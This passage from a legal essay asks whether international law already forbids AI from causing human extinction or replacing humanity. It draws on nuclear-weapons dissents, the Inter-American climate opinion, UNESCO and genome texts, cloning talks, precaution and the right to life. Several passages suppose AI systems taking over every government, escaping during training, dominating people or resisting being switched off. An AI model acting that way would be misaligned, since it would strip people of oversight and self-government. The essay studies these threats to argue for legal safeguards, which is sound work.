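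The third argument is better because it does not depend on what anyone promised in 1945. Under it, a state cannot use the defence that nothing forbids its conduct. A claimant would still have to show that the state had breached an obligation, because lacking a right to do something is not quite the same as having a duty not to do it. Shahabuddeen partly addressed this problem by relying on the duty to respect other states' sovereignty.

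The fourth would be the most valuable in a case about AI, because it reverses the burden of proof. A government that let a company build a system capable of ending mankind would have to point to a rule that authorised it, and it is hard to think of one. Shahabuddeen mocked the view that no such authorisation is needed with a story from Herodotus, in which the Persian king Cambyses asked his judges whether he could marry his sister. They replied that they knew of no law allowing it, but that another law allowed the king of Persia to do as he pleased.

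All four arguments depend on the act being able to destroy mankind. For Shahabuddeen, a risk of this was enough, because the conscience of the world cannot be expected to wait and see whether a particular use destroys the species. But he did require evidence that the international community believed in the risk. For nuclear weapons he had plenty, including treaty preambles and a document that the General Assembly adopted by consensus in 1978, according to which mankind faces an "unprecedented threat of self-extinction". The record on AI is thinner. At Bletchley Park in 2023, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged a potential for "catastrophic" harm from advanced AI, but the Declaration on Future Generations of 2024 does not mention extinction. A General Assembly resolution that plainly recognized the risk of extinction from AI would fill much of this gap, even though it would only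 be soft law.

Judge Christopher Weeramantry of Sri Lanka reached the broadest conclusion, that the threat or use of nuclear weapons is unlawful in any circumstances. He relied more than anyone else on future generations. He argued that their rights, once embryonic, had become part of international law through treaties, scholarship and general principles. Plutonium-239, a by-product of nuclear explosions, has a half-life of more than 20,000 years, so a nuclear war might harm people born long after its cause had been forgotten.

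Weeramantry also made a version of Shahabuddeen's argument from foundations, which he borrowed from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Hart observed that law is concerned with arrangements for continued existence, not with those of a "suicide club". Weeramantry reasoned that any rule allowing the destruction of the community would therefore undermine the legal system it belonged to. This is persuasive as an account of what law is for, but a sceptic can answer that many legal systems have contained rules that helped to destroy them, and that an irrational rule can still be legally valid.

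### The majority's silence

The majority found that nuclear weapons could destroy civilisation, but never said whether a state could lawfully do that. What follows from this silence?

An opponent will argue that the precedent amounts to a rejection of the argument from survival. On this view, nuclear weapons are the strongest case the argument has had, yet eleven judges voted that there is no "comprehensive and universal" prohibition of them as such. If concern for human survival did not produce a rule against nuclear weapons, it is unlikely to produce one against AI.

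The opinion supports a narrower reading. The General Assembly had asked about "any circumstance", which includes small weapons as well as large ones. Britain gave the example of a low-yield weapon used against warships on the high seas, where few civilians might die. The Court said it could not tell whether such limited uses were feasible or whether they would escalate. It therefore never ruled on a use likely to end mankind. It also did not treat that gap as permission. Bedjaoui, speaking for himself, wrote that what international law does not expressly prohibit is not "therefore authorized".

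The narrower reading is probably right, so the wording of any question put to the Court would matter. If the General Assembly asked whether states may permit the development of advanced AI, the question would cover systems that design medicines, and the Court would very likely answer that there is no general prohibition. The Court would find it harder to give that answer if the Assembly asked whether a state may knowingly allow the release of a system that is likely to kill most people. Even then, an advocate could cite two dissents but no majority opinion in support.

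The Court also did not consider a state's use of nuclear weapons within its own borders, because none of the states before it had raised the matter. A country that hands its own government to AI would be acting within its borders too, at least at first.

### A peremptory norm by four votes to three

Chile and Colombia asked the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which applies the American Convention on Human Rights, what states must do about the climate emergency. The Court answered in Advisory Opinion 32/25, adopted on 29 May 2025 and delivered on 3 July. According to *Jus Cogens and the Climate Crisis* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), by the lawyer Markus Gehring, it was the first international court to recognise as a peremptory norm the duty not to cause irreversible damage to the climate and environment.

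The Inter-American Court of Human Rights words the prohibition differently in two texts. Point 8 of its conclusions refers to a peremptory prohibition of human conduct that "may irreversibly affect the interdependence and vital balance of the common ecosystem" on which the life of species depends. Its official summary, *Climate Emergency and Human Rights* (2025), refers instead to "causing massive and irreversible damage to the environment". The first version covers conduct that creates a risk, while the second seems to require large-scale damage. Neither mentions human extinction, although the Court described the risks of climate change as existential.

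The Court's reasoning is close to Shahabuddeen's. States already accept certain human rights and peremptory prohibitions, and people can enjoy those rights only on a habitable planet. Without a categorical ban on making the planet uninhabitable, the law would undermine the conditions for enforcing everything else it protects. The Court applied the principle of effectiveness, under which a court interprets rights so that they achieve their purpose, and concluded that the duty to preserve the planet's equilibrium must also be peremptory. A majority had now accepted an argument that only dissenting judges made in 1996, although this was a regional court ruling on a different subject.

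ICONnect Blog's *When Climate Reached the Inter-American Court of Human Rights* reports that the Court decided this point by four votes to three. Judges Humberto Sierra Porto and Patricia Pérez Goldberg and the Court's president, Nancy Hernández López, dissented. In *Voto de la Jueza Nancy Hernández López*, Hernández López (2025) also dissented from the Court's recognition of nature as a holder of rights. She argued that the Convention defines a "person" as every human being, that judges may not use interpretation to change who holds rights, and that the states would have to amend the Convention or adopt a new treaty to do so.

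Under her argument about nature, a court could not interpret the Convention as giving AI systems rights, as successionists might one day ask it to. But she also insisted that a case needs a victim the court can identify, and an advocate for people who may never be born cannot provide one.

The more serious objection to the peremptory norm is about method. The International Law Commission's test depends on whether states accept a norm as peremptory, but the Inter-American Court deduced this one from what is needed to protect human rights. Gehring acknowledges that the court did not follow the Commission's method, and that several states had denied before the International Court of Justice that climate duties are peremptory. He still defends the result. Vanuatu, Burkina Faso, Kiribati and others from different regions had argued for peremptory status or raised the possibility, and he suggests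 reading the test of acceptance more dynamically when human life itself is under threat.

This defence is weaker than the Court's moral case. A peremptory norm can override states' treaties because states have accepted it, and even a grave threat is not evidence that they have. The deduction may also apply too widely. Human rights depend on food, working courts and electricity as well as on a stable ecosystem, and nobody thinks that closing a courthouse breaches a peremptory norm. The argument depends on the words "massive" and "irreversible" to exclude such cases.

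Other courts have not adopted the finding so far, including the International Court of Justice, which gave its climate opinion twenty days later. *The Right to Health in the Age of Climate Accountability* (Le Moli, 2026) sets out what the climate opinions of three international courts have in common, which includes a stringent duty of due diligence and a duty to cooperate but not the peremptory norm.

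### Does the reasoning carry over to AI?

The wording of Advisory Opinion 32/25 already covers some AI disasters. If machines built factories across the continents and heated the oceans until little else could live there, the people who built and released those machines would have engaged in conduct that irreversibly affected the common ecosystem. But the wording would not cover the release by an AI system of a virus that killed only humans, because the forests would grow back and most other species would do well.

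The reasoning also applies to AI replacing humanity. Human rights depend on a stable ecosystem only because people need one to live, but they depend directly on there being people. A court that accepted the argument for protecting the ecosystem would find it awkward to reject the argument for protecting human existence. It would still want evidence. The Inter-American Court took its facts mainly from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose summaries governments approve line by line, and Gehring quotes its view that states have reached a consensus on existential environmental risks. States have reached no such consensus on AI.

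*Loss of control* is harder to oppose by arguing from survival, because people survive it. Shahabuddeen's third argument still applies, however. He objected to any right to act in ways that could "deprive the sovereignty of all other States of meaning". He was thinking of annihilation, but an AI system that took over every government would have that effect even if everyone lived. By this argument, no state has a right to release such a system on the others. The argument does not rule out a state giving up its own independence.

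An advocate could also adapt the Inter-American argument by arguing that rights are enforceable only if officials obey courts and people can replace their governments. If AI systems ignored courts and voters and nobody could switch them off, rights could not be enforced. The American Convention supports this because it bars states from suspending the right to take part in government, even in an emergency. Still, a right does not become a peremptory norm because one treaty protects it in emergencies, and an argument about an uninhabitable planet does not easily extend to an unresponsive government.

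For *gradual displacement*, climate law is a better precedent than the law on nuclear weapons. Like gradual displacement, climate change comes from millions of small and mostly lawful acts rather than from one person's order, and the Inter-American Court was still willing to treat their combined effect as a legal matter. But scientists can measure emissions and estimate each country's share, while there is no similar measure of human influence and no agreed point at which its loss becomes irreversible. A falling birth rate is also reversible until quite late, so a prohibition of irreversible harm might apply too late to be of much use.

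*Chosen succession* separates the two arguments. The Inter-American Court reasoned from what people need to enjoy their rights. If the last generation lives in comfort and dies of old age, its members have enjoyed their rights, and there is nobody after them to lack anything. Like the duties to future generations in the environmental texts, the argument applies only if there are people. A peremptory norm would help because states could not agree to set it aside, but the Court's reasoning does not produce one that covers this case.

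Shahabuddeen's argument, at least as he worded it, applies even to a society that consents to its own destruction. He wrote that a civilised society is not one that "knowingly destroys itself, or knowingly allows itself to be ...", so consent does not answer his objection. A successionist would reply that nothing is being destroyed, because AI would carry on civilisation and might also maintain states, with their flags, borders and seats at the United Nations. Shahabuddeen wrote of "mankind and its civilization" together and had no reason in 1996 to consider what would follow if civilisation continued without mankind. His sentence about a world without people suggests that he would not have called the result a state, but he did not have to explain why.

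## Arguing from the human species: the UNESCO, genome and cloning texts

Machines could carry on human civilisation, but not the human species. A duty to preserve the species would therefore answer a successionist more directly than Shahabuddeen's argument about a world without states. Governments have adopted several texts that contain such a duty or something close to it, most of them after February 1997, when scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep. The wording of these texts comes closer than any other to forbidding AI from replacing humanity, but the broadest of them are soft law and the one binding treaty is about genes.

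### A duty to perpetuate humankind

The best clause for an advocate is Article 3 of the *Declaration on the Responsibilities of the Present Generations Towards Future Generations*, which UNESCO's member states adopted on 12 November 1997. Article 3 calls on people now alive to strive for the "maintenance and perpetuation of humankind" while respecting human dignity. Under the article, nobody may therefore undermine "the nature and form of human life" in any way.

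Article 3 protects the existence of humankind as a whole, not just a resource people will need. It calls for serious efforts but does not require success. The duty falls on "the present generations" in general, not specifically on those with the power to cause replacement. Article 12 helps a little, since it says that private bodies as well as states should take responsibility for promoting the Declaration's ideals. The Declaration is soft law, so a breach has no legal consequences.

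The environmental clauses are weakened by a reading on which they apply only if humankind continues. Article 3 cannot sensibly be read that way, because the duty it gives states is to perpetuate humankind. It therefore covers a case in which people vote to let AI succeed them and the last voters die childless, and also the last stage of gradual displacement. It would not require governments to press people into having children, because governments must respect human dignity. A government could pay for childcare, for example, but could not punish couples who want no children.

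Article 3 is less useful if people live on under AI rule. Its phrase "form of human life" probably refers to biology, since UNESCO's members had adopted a declaration on the human genome the day before, though an advocate might argue that it includes self-government. Article 2 is a better basis for that argument because it calls for every effort to ensure that future as well as present generations have "full freedom of choice as to their political, economic and social systems". People who cannot switch off the AI systems that govern them have no such freedom. A majority that voted for succession would be taking that freedom away from everyone born later, even though it could claim to be exercising its own freedom under Article 2.

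Under Article 6, scientific and technological progress should not "impair or compromise the preservation of the human and other species". An advocate can object to all four forms of replacement by citing Articles 2, 3 and 6 together, but not by citing the Charter, the Rio Declaration or the Climate Convention.

The Declaration is a good model for a treaty but weak evidence of customary law. UNESCO's members, which did not include the United States in 1997, used "should" in most of it, and no state appears to have restrained a technology because it thought Article 3 required this. UNESCO's *Declaration of Ethical Principles in relation to Climate Change* (2017) cites the Declaration in the first line of its preamble, and the United Nations system's eight common principles on future generations build on it, but these references don't show that governments feel bound by it.

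### The draft declaration of 2015

Before the 2015 Paris climate conference, the French president, François Hollande, asked the lawyer and former environment minister Corinne Lepage to prepare a declaration of the rights of humankind. Her group's draft contains four principles, six rights and six duties. One principle, the continuity of humankind's existence, requires people to act prudently and do everything they can to prevent serious or irreversible consequences for later generations. Under the draft, present generations also have a duty to direct scientific and technical progress towards the preservation and health of the human species and other species.

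The draft also gives humankind a right to choose its own destiny freely, which a successionist could cite in favour of a voluntary handover to AI. The principle of continuity is a good answer, because the two provisions have to be read together, and a choice to end humankind would nullify the principle.

Cities, bar associations and other organisations have endorsed the draft, but the UN General Assembly has not adopted it. It is therefore a proposal, with less authority than the UNESCO Declaration. States did not take up the draft's principle of continuity when they negotiated the Declaration on Future Generations in 2024.

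### UNESCO's recommendation on AI

UNESCO's members adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021, and UNESCO published it in 2022. In the preamble they "noted" the 1997 Declaration, in a long list that also includes documents on internet policy and archives. The Recommendation's objectives, values and principles do not include the duty to perpetuate humankind. The nearest equivalent is an objective in paragraph 8, "to safeguard the interests of present and future generations".

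An opponent of a prohibition will reasonably point out that states could have used the perpetuation duty when they wrote about AI, and did not. This omission does not show that they rejected the duty. In 2021 most governments were worried about biased algorithms and surveillance, and few officials expected AI systems that could threaten the species.

The Recommendation is more useful against loss of control. Under paragraph 14, no human being or community should be "harmed or subordinated", politically or otherwise, at any stage in the life of an AI system. Paragraph 26 calls for "final human determination" when a decision may have irreversible effects. In paragraph 36, UNESCO's members accepted that people may choose to "cede control in limited contexts", but added that an AI system can never replace ultimate human responsibility.

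If a parliament voted to transfer all its powers permanently to an AI system, its members could say they had complied with paragraph 26 because humans made the final decision. But a transfer of all powers is not a "limited context", and afterwards no human would make the final decision about anything. Paragraph 36 therefore supports an objection to deliberately handing control to AI as well as to losing it by accident.

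States apply the Recommendation "on a voluntary basis". The United States was again outside UNESCO when member states adopted the text. It rejoined in 2023, then announced in 2025 that it would leave at the end of 2026.

### The genome as a symbolic heritage

UNESCO's members adopted the *Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights* (1997) the day before the declaration on future generations. Article 1 describes the human genome as the basis of the human family's "fundamental unity" and, "in a symbolic sense", the heritage of humanity.

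The word "symbolic" was a late addition. According to *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity* (Kabata and Thaldar, 2023), UNESCO's bioethics committee first proposed calling the genome the common heritage of mankind, the term states had already used for the deep seabed. The dispute was again about ownership. In 1991 the US National Institutes of Health had applied for patents on 337 gene fragments, and many scientists feared that private firms would claim exclusive rights to the rest of the genome. Developing countries worried that a common heritage would let foreign companies use it freely, while richer countries disliked holding it in common. Government experts agreed to call the genome a heritage only in a symbolic sense.

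The bioethics committee's second aim was "safeguarding the integrity of the human species". But the Declaration does not require the species to keep its present form. Under Article 3, the genome "by its nature evolves". Article 24 mentions germ-line interventions (changes that children inherit) only as practices that "could be" contrary to human dignity, and gives the committee the task of advising on them.

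Article 11 more firmly rules out practices contrary to human dignity, "such as reproductive cloning of human beings", and calls on states to work together to identify others. Because cloning is only an example, an advocate might propose adding the creation of an AI successor to the list. This would be difficult, since Article 11 belongs to a chapter on genome research and a company can build an AI system without touching anyone's genes. The article works better as a model than as a precedent, because a treaty on AI could similarly ban one practice by name and let the parties identify others later.

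### A binding ban on heritable changes

The Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine is a treaty of the Council of Europe, an organisation of European states separate from the European Union. It is usually called the Oviedo Convention, after the Spanish city where states signed it in April 1997, and about thirty states have ratified it. Article 13 allows doctors and researchers to modify a person's genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if they do not aim to change the genome of any descendants.

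The official commentary, the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997), explains that genetics may put at risk not just the individual or society but "the human species itself". The drafters therefore wrote an operative clause that binds states and restricts private laboratories, without waiting for anyone to suffer harm. An advocate can cite this against the objection that human survival is too vague a concern for a treaty.

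Article 13 turns on the word "aim". Radiotherapy for cancer can damage a patient's sperm or eggs, but the Explanatory Report makes clear that Article 13 does not forbid it, because the doctor is trying to cure the patient. Harder cases arose in Britain during the debate on replacing faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, in order to prevent an inherited disease. As *Germline Genetic Modification and Identity* describes, it was unclear whether the benefit to later generations was a second aim or only a foreseen effect. (Britain has not signed the Convention.)

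If states copied this wording and banned any AI system built with the aim of replacing humanity, the ban would cover a successionist who set out to build humanity's successor, but not a company that lost control of a system it had built to design medicines. Very few people want AI to kill everyone, and gradual displacement can happen without anyone wanting it. The ban would therefore be useful mainly against chosen succession.

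The Convention also provides for review, and when new tools made it much easier to edit genes, the responsible committee spent about a year and a half re-examining Article 13. According to the Council of Europe's *Conclusions of the re-examination process of Article 13* (2022), the committee decided not to change the article but clarified that the ban covers research as well as treatment, so nobody may use a modified embryo to start a pregnancy. The ban was written before gene editing was practical and stayed in place afterwards, at least among the states that had accepted it.

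### The cloning vote

Almost every government opposed reproductive cloning, but an attempt to ban it by worldwide treaty failed, as Langlois (2017) explains in *The global governance of human cloning*. In 2001 France and Germany asked the UN General Assembly to prepare a treaty against cloning babies. Some governments also wanted to ban research cloning, in which scientists create a cloned embryo for its cells and never place it in a womb. They feared that a treaty against reproductive cloning alone would imply that research cloning was acceptable. Governments that hoped research cloning would lead to new medicines would not accept the wider ban.

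In November 2003 the UN General Assembly's legal committee voted 80 to 79 to suspend talks on a cloning treaty, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003). The Assembly gave up on a treaty and in March 2005 adopted the non-binding UN Declaration on Human Cloning by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The declaration asks governments to ban all forms of human cloning, but only "inasmuch as" they conflict with human dignity and the protection of human life. A government that believes research cloning is compatible with both can continue to allow it and still claim to comply.

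UNESCO's experts took up the idea of a treaty in 2008 and changed their minds twice in the next two years. By 2010 Germany, which had helped start the process, no longer supported a treaty. The experts recommended a binding ban again in 2015, but Langlois found that no practical steps had followed.

The 2005 vote is poor evidence of customary law because fewer than half of the UN's members supported the declaration. National laws are better evidence because many countries have banned reproductive cloning on their own.

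In the cloning talks, governments agreed on the central point and still failed to secure a ban, which should worry anyone who wants a rule on AI. They would surely agree that nobody should build a system that exterminates humanity. But some would want to stop the development of advanced AI, while others would refuse any wording that might threaten their medical research or their companies. They could also disagree about chosen succession, if one government saw a voluntary handover as self-determination. The cloning talks suggest that a narrow ban leaving the disputed research to national law has a better chance, although France and Germany could not get one.

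### A treaty to preserve the human species

Three health lawyers working in the United States made the most ambitious proposal, a draft "Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species", in *Protecting the Endangered Human* (Annas, Andrews and Isasi 2002). They had revised the draft after a conference at Boston University.

Annas and colleagues argued that people have human rights because they all belong to one species. They expected that if parents could clone children or change their children's genes, they would go on to try to have "better" children, and eventually a new species or subspecies, the "posthuman", would emerge. Posthumans might see ordinary people as inferior and fit for "slavery or slaughter", and ordinary people might foresee this and attack first. Annas and colleagues called this danger a "predictable potential for genocide". They concluded that species-altering experiments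 concern everyone, so no scientist or company has the right to decide on them alone. Only a body that represents the whole world could do so, and they saw the United Nations as the only candidate.

They also wanted a treaty to reverse the burden of proof. While an experiment is legal, its opponents have to show that it is dangerous, but under a treaty ban, those who want to go ahead would have to persuade governments to change the law. A treaty could impose this reversal directly, whereas Shahabuddeen had to derive a similar one from general principles.

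The draft Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species contains only two prohibitions. Parties must take all reasonable action, including passing criminal laws, to stop anyone from starting a pregnancy with an intentionally modified embryo (Article 1) or by cloning (Article 2). They must also supervise fertility clinics and embryo research. Article 5 rules out reservations, so a state could not join and exempt itself from either ban. The draft does not prohibit killing all humans, so an AI system that did so would not breach it.

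#### The critics

Many critics reject the idea that there is a fixed human nature to preserve. Fenton (2006), in *Liberal Eugenics and Human Nature*, objects that Annas assumes what he needs to prove. New technology raises the question of whether any part of being human is, or ought to be, unchangeable, and Annas answers by declaring that some parts are. *Is selecting better than modifying* adds the biological objection that there is no single human genome to protect, since an average person's genome differs from the reference version at more than four million points and all genomes change over time. The philosopher John Harris, whose arguments Kabata and Thaldar summarise, points out that people already take in biological material from animals through vaccines and transplants, and that nobody thinks this threatens the species.

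Gregg (2023), in *Regulating genetic engineering guided by human dignity, not genetic essentialism*, also denies that the genome has a moral status of its own, but still wants genetic engineering regulated. He would protect future persons' ability to make their own decisions, which people alive today hold in trust for them. This idea is more useful than genetic purity for the argument about AI, because people under AI rule would have normal human genes but no decisions to make. It still depends on there being future persons, so it does not help if people stop having children.

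Other opponents appealed to freedom or to the market. The law professor John Robertson argued that cloning could be a form of reproduction that deserves legal protection. The biologist Lee Silver thought that parents' wish to give their children an advantage would make genetic enhancement unstoppable. Gregory Stock, another advocate of genetic enhancement, predicted that a treaty would be unenforceable because every country would have an economic reason to break it and capture the market.

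#### Why no such treaty followed

Annas and colleagues saw the worldwide condemnation of cloning as a "unique opportunity" for governments to begin working together. That opportunity was lost when the UN talks failed. The draft by Annas and colleagues was harder to accept than the French and German plan because it also banned heritable genetic changes that might prevent disease. Langlois describes a wider move from treaties to voluntary rules, partly because governments had found treaties slow and rigid.

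National law also made a treaty seem less urgent. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Article 1 of the draft would have prohibited this editing. A Chinese court imprisoned him under national law, and governments did not start negotiating a treaty.

China gave up little by punishing He Jiankui, because few countries saw much money or military power in edited babies. A government would have less reason to punish one of its own AI companies. Stock's prediction about the market was probably exaggerated for genetic enhancement, but it describes competition over AI rather well.

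### Altered humans and machines

The rules against altering the human species do not themselves extend well to replacing it with machines. Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention and both bans in the draft of 2002 apply to things people do to embryos, eggs or sperm, and AI systems could take over every government in Europe without changing anyone's genes.

The moral case against machines replacing humanity is easier to make than the case against gene editing, because the critics' best objection, that the human species is hard to define, no longer works. It is hard to say how many edited genes would turn a person into a posthuman, and a species that has always evolved has no obvious form to defend. But if people die out and machines take their place, no definition of "human" is broad enough to count the machines as a continuation of the species. An advocate who relies on Article 3 of UNESCO's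 declaration on future generations can therefore use the word "humankind" without a theory of human nature.

Genetically altered people would also keep their legal protection. A child with edited genes is born to human parents and has human rights, and the Universal Declaration on the Human Genome forbids discrimination based on genetic characteristics. If her descendants gradually replaced everyone else, humankind would arguably have continued in a different form. The first sentence of Article 3 of the UNESCO declaration on future generations concerns the perpetuation of humankind, and the second concerns the "nature and form of human life". Replacement by her descendants would satisfy the first sentence, though perhaps not the second, while replacement by machines would satisfy neither.

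The fear of genocide applies only partly to AI. Like posthumans, AI systems might treat people as inferior, and people might attack them first. But posthumans would be a small minority for generations, while an AI system can be copied as fast as its owner can find computers to run it. People would have less time to notice the danger, which is a reason to act earlier than the rules on genetics would require. On the other hand, Annas and his co-authors had human history as evidence of how human groups treat one another, while nobody knows whether an AI system would want to dominate people.

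A ban on altering people also has two practical advantages that a ban on replacing them with machines would lack. First, a doctor breaks it at a clear moment, by starting a pregnancy. Companies train AI systems for many purposes, and no single step marks the beginning of a successor. Second, the experiment may harm an identifiable person, the child. Annas and colleagues thought the danger to such children justified their treaty even without the argument about the species.

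Protecting people's biological form can even conflict with protecting their control over their own affairs. Some people want to enhance human intelligence so that humans can keep up with AI, and Sutton counts AI-augmented humans among the possible successors. Suppose a party to the Oviedo Convention edited embryos in the hope that its citizens would remain able to supervise its machines. It would breach Article 13, while a neighbouring party that left its citizens' genes alone and handed its government to AI would not. Copying the genome texts would protect only biological form, so someone drafting a rule against replacement would have to decide which of the two to protect.

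## Connecting a clause to AI: prevention, precaution and the right to life

The texts on the human species are either soft law or limited to genes, and most of the other clauses can only guide how a court interprets another rule, as the International Court of Justice held for intergenerational equity in 2025. An advocate therefore needs a binding rule that is open to interpretation and broad enough to cover AI. One candidate is the right to life, which requires states to protect people from some dangers as well as to refrain from killing them. Another is the customary duty to prevent significant harm to other states.

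### An argument that states must already regulate AI

Three law professors in Hong Kong have argued that states are already under a duty to act. In the Michigan Journal of International Law, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, reason in five steps:

1. Experts disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction, but the risk is not zero and nobody could reverse the harm.
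2. Under Rio Principle 15, states that face serious or irreversible damage may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" to postpone cost-effective measures. This is the *precautionary principle*.
3. Precaution has become a general principle of international law and applies beyond the environment.
4. The right to life obliges states to protect people from threats to their lives, and precaution extends that duty to threats that are grave but uncertain.
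5. States must therefore regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

Step 1 is fairly safe. Precaution exists for disputes in which the evidence is incomplete, so it can apply even though opponents of AI regulation call the danger imaginary. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group, complained that a Californian safety bill would force developers to engage in "speculative fiction". In 1991, during the negotiations on the Climate Convention, Vanuatu's ambassador said that small island states could not wait for conclusive evidence of global warming: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." In the case of extermination, the proof would literally kill us. The threshold for precaution is low, since the Seabed Disputes Chamber required only "plausible indications of potential risks" in its 2011 opinion on mining.

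### Does precaution apply outside environmental law?

The difficulty with step 2 is that the measures states may not postpone under Principle 15 are those "to prevent environmental degradation", and a virus that killed only people would hardly degrade the environment in the ordinary sense.

Step 3 is meant to solve this. Druzin and colleagues point to treaties on chemicals and biotechnology that include precaution, and to a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement that lets governments adopt provisional health measures when scientific evidence is insufficient. In a case about medicines, a European Union court extended precaution to health and consumer safety and called it a general principle of EU law. *The principles of prevention and precaution in international law* describes how precaution, known to only a few specialists around 1990, became "a new general principle of international law"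 within a decade.

Other authorities disagree. In 2007 the environmental lawyer Arie Trouwborst concluded that precaution's reach in general international law is "restricted to the environment". In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body, ruling on a European ban on hormone-treated beef, found that the precautionary principle "still awaits authoritative formulation" outside environmental law. A WTO panel went further in a 2006 dispute over genetically modified crops, noting that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law.

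Druzin and colleagues cite all three in footnotes. Their main reply is that precaution was always about people. The Rio Declaration places human beings at its centre, and the Stockholm Declaration warns that man's power to transform his surroundings can do "incalculable harm" if used wrongly. This is a good answer to the objection that precaution protects only nature, but it doesn't show that states have accepted precaution for every technology. Where precaution applies to food or medicines, it does so because a treaty or an EU court extended it to them, and EU law binds only EU members. This suggests that states extend precaution one subject at a time, and they have not yet extended it to AI and extinction.

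It is also unclear whether precaution ever requires a state to act. Principle 15 removes an excuse for delay but does not require any action. The international lawyer James Crawford thought it might mean only that precautionary regulation is justified, while Judge Cançado Trindade thought it might amount to an obligation. Trouwborst sides with Druzin and colleagues, holding that states must act when they have reasonable grounds to fear serious or irreversible environmental harm.

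The weaker reading would still help a government that wanted to restrict AI. If it banned the training of certain systems and another state called the ban an unlawful barrier to trade, the government could answer that it did not need to be certain of the harm. In a 2001 dispute over asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that a state may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists.

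Critics also rely on the words "cost-effective". The law professor John McGinnis argues that regulating AI would cost more than it gains, because AI's benefits are certain and its existential risks are not. Druzin and colleagues reply that a measure is cost-effective if it reaches a goal at the lowest cost, whether or not the goal is worth that cost. They add that Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of precaution, accepts an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for disasters whose probability nobody can calculate.

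### Who has to prove the danger?

Some supporters of precaution want whoever runs a hazardous activity to prove that it is safe. Judge Shahabuddeen wanted something similar for nuclear weapons. The International Court of Justice considered the burden of proof in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010). According to InforMEA's case summary, Uruguay had authorised two pulp mills on its bank of the river, which forms its border with Argentina. Argentina argued that the precautionary approach reversed the burden of proof, and Uruguay contested this. The Court held that precaution might be relevant to interpreting the two countries' treaty about the river, but that this did not shift the burden. It found that Uruguay had failed to notify Argentina properly but had not breached its duty to prevent pollution.

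The judgment contains little else on precaution. *Separate opinion of Judge Cançado Trindade* points out that both countries had invoked prevention and precaution as principles and that the Court chose not to dwell on them.

Druzin and colleagues concede that reversing the burden of proof does not yet have sufficient international support. They still think it would be logical for AI, because developers hold most of the information about their own systems. States have occasionally written such a rule. Under a 1992 treaty on the north-east Atlantic, governments that wanted to keep the option to dump certain radioactive waste at sea had to report studies showing that it would cause no hazard. An AI treaty could do the same. Without such a treaty, a claimant has to prove the danger, which is much easier when a government's own experts have documented it than when a company keeps its test results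 secret.

### The right to life

Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives every human being a right to life. The United States is a party to the Covenant. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it, so an advocate making a claim against China would have to rely on customary law, which Druzin and colleagues believe includes the right to life.

Human rights law binds states but imposes no direct duties on companies. Under the UN's Guiding Principles, companies should respect human rights, but the principles are soft law. The claim against a government must therefore be that it failed to protect people from a company's AI system, which raises the question of how certain the danger must be.

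The European Court of Human Rights set a strict test in *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998). A teacher had become obsessed with a pupil, whom he shot and wounded, and had killed the pupil's father. The judges asked whether the police knew, or ought to have known, of "a real and immediate risk" to the life of an identified person, and found that the family had not shown this. Most complaints about AI would fail that test, because nobody can identify the victims or say when they would be harmed.

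For dangerous activities the same court has been less demanding. In 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people in the houses below. Experts had warned the authorities two years earlier. The court held Turkey responsible, although nobody could have predicted the day or who would die. A state must regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of a dangerous activity and make those who run it take practical precautions. The court has also applied the duty to protect life to mudslides in Russia, so the threat need not come from a person.

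The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, takes a similar view in General Comment 36 of 2018. States must respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats", and they can breach the right to life even if nobody dies. Yuval Shany, the comment's lead author, compared waiting until the last minute to "closing the stable door after the horse has bolted".

Druzin and colleagues are too optimistic about one of their cases. They cite a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders against Australia to show that the Committee will consider threats 10 to 15 years away. It did, but it rejected the right-to-life claim, partly because that period left Australia time to protect the islanders. It upheld their claims about their homes and culture. An advocate would have to explain why AI is different. If a system might escape during training and nobody could then recover it, the last chance to protect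 anyone comes before training starts, even if the deaths come 15 years later.

A clause on future generations can help interpret "reasonably foreseeable". It does not need to create a duty here, because Article 6 already does. General Comment 36 already describes environmental damage as a threat to the ability of "present and future generations to enjoy the right to life", and it endorses a precautionary approach there. An advocate can argue that if a danger to people born in 2060 counts when carbon dioxide causes it, it should also count when an AI system does.

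*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) argues that the law could require an off-switch even in AI systems that had rights of their own, because humans would keep their right to protection. It says states must protect humans from AI as individuals, as members of communities "and as a species". The paper relies partly on General Comment 36 and *Osman*, but these support protecting individuals, because Article 6 gives the right to "every human being" and *Osman* was about one family. They do not establish a right of the species, which would matter greatly if humanity dwindled without anyone being killed.

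The right to life supports most of Druzin and colleagues' argument, which would lose little without step 3. A court that treated training a dangerous AI system like running a rubbish tip would not need a general principle of precaution, because it would ask only whether the threat was foreseeable and what the state had done about it.

The Covenant covers people within a state's territory and subject to its jurisdiction, and lawyers dispute how far it protects people abroad from something a state allows at home. In 2025 the International Court of Justice found it unnecessary to settle this question. The dispute matters less for extermination, because the state's own residents would die too and can complain about the risk to themselves.

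### The duty to prevent significant harm

The customary duty to prevent harm binds both China and the United States, whatever treaties they have joined. It goes back to a 1941 arbitration over a Canadian smelter whose fumes damaged property in the United States. The International Court of Justice restated the duty at length in its climate opinion, which the United Nations circulated to governments in August 2025.

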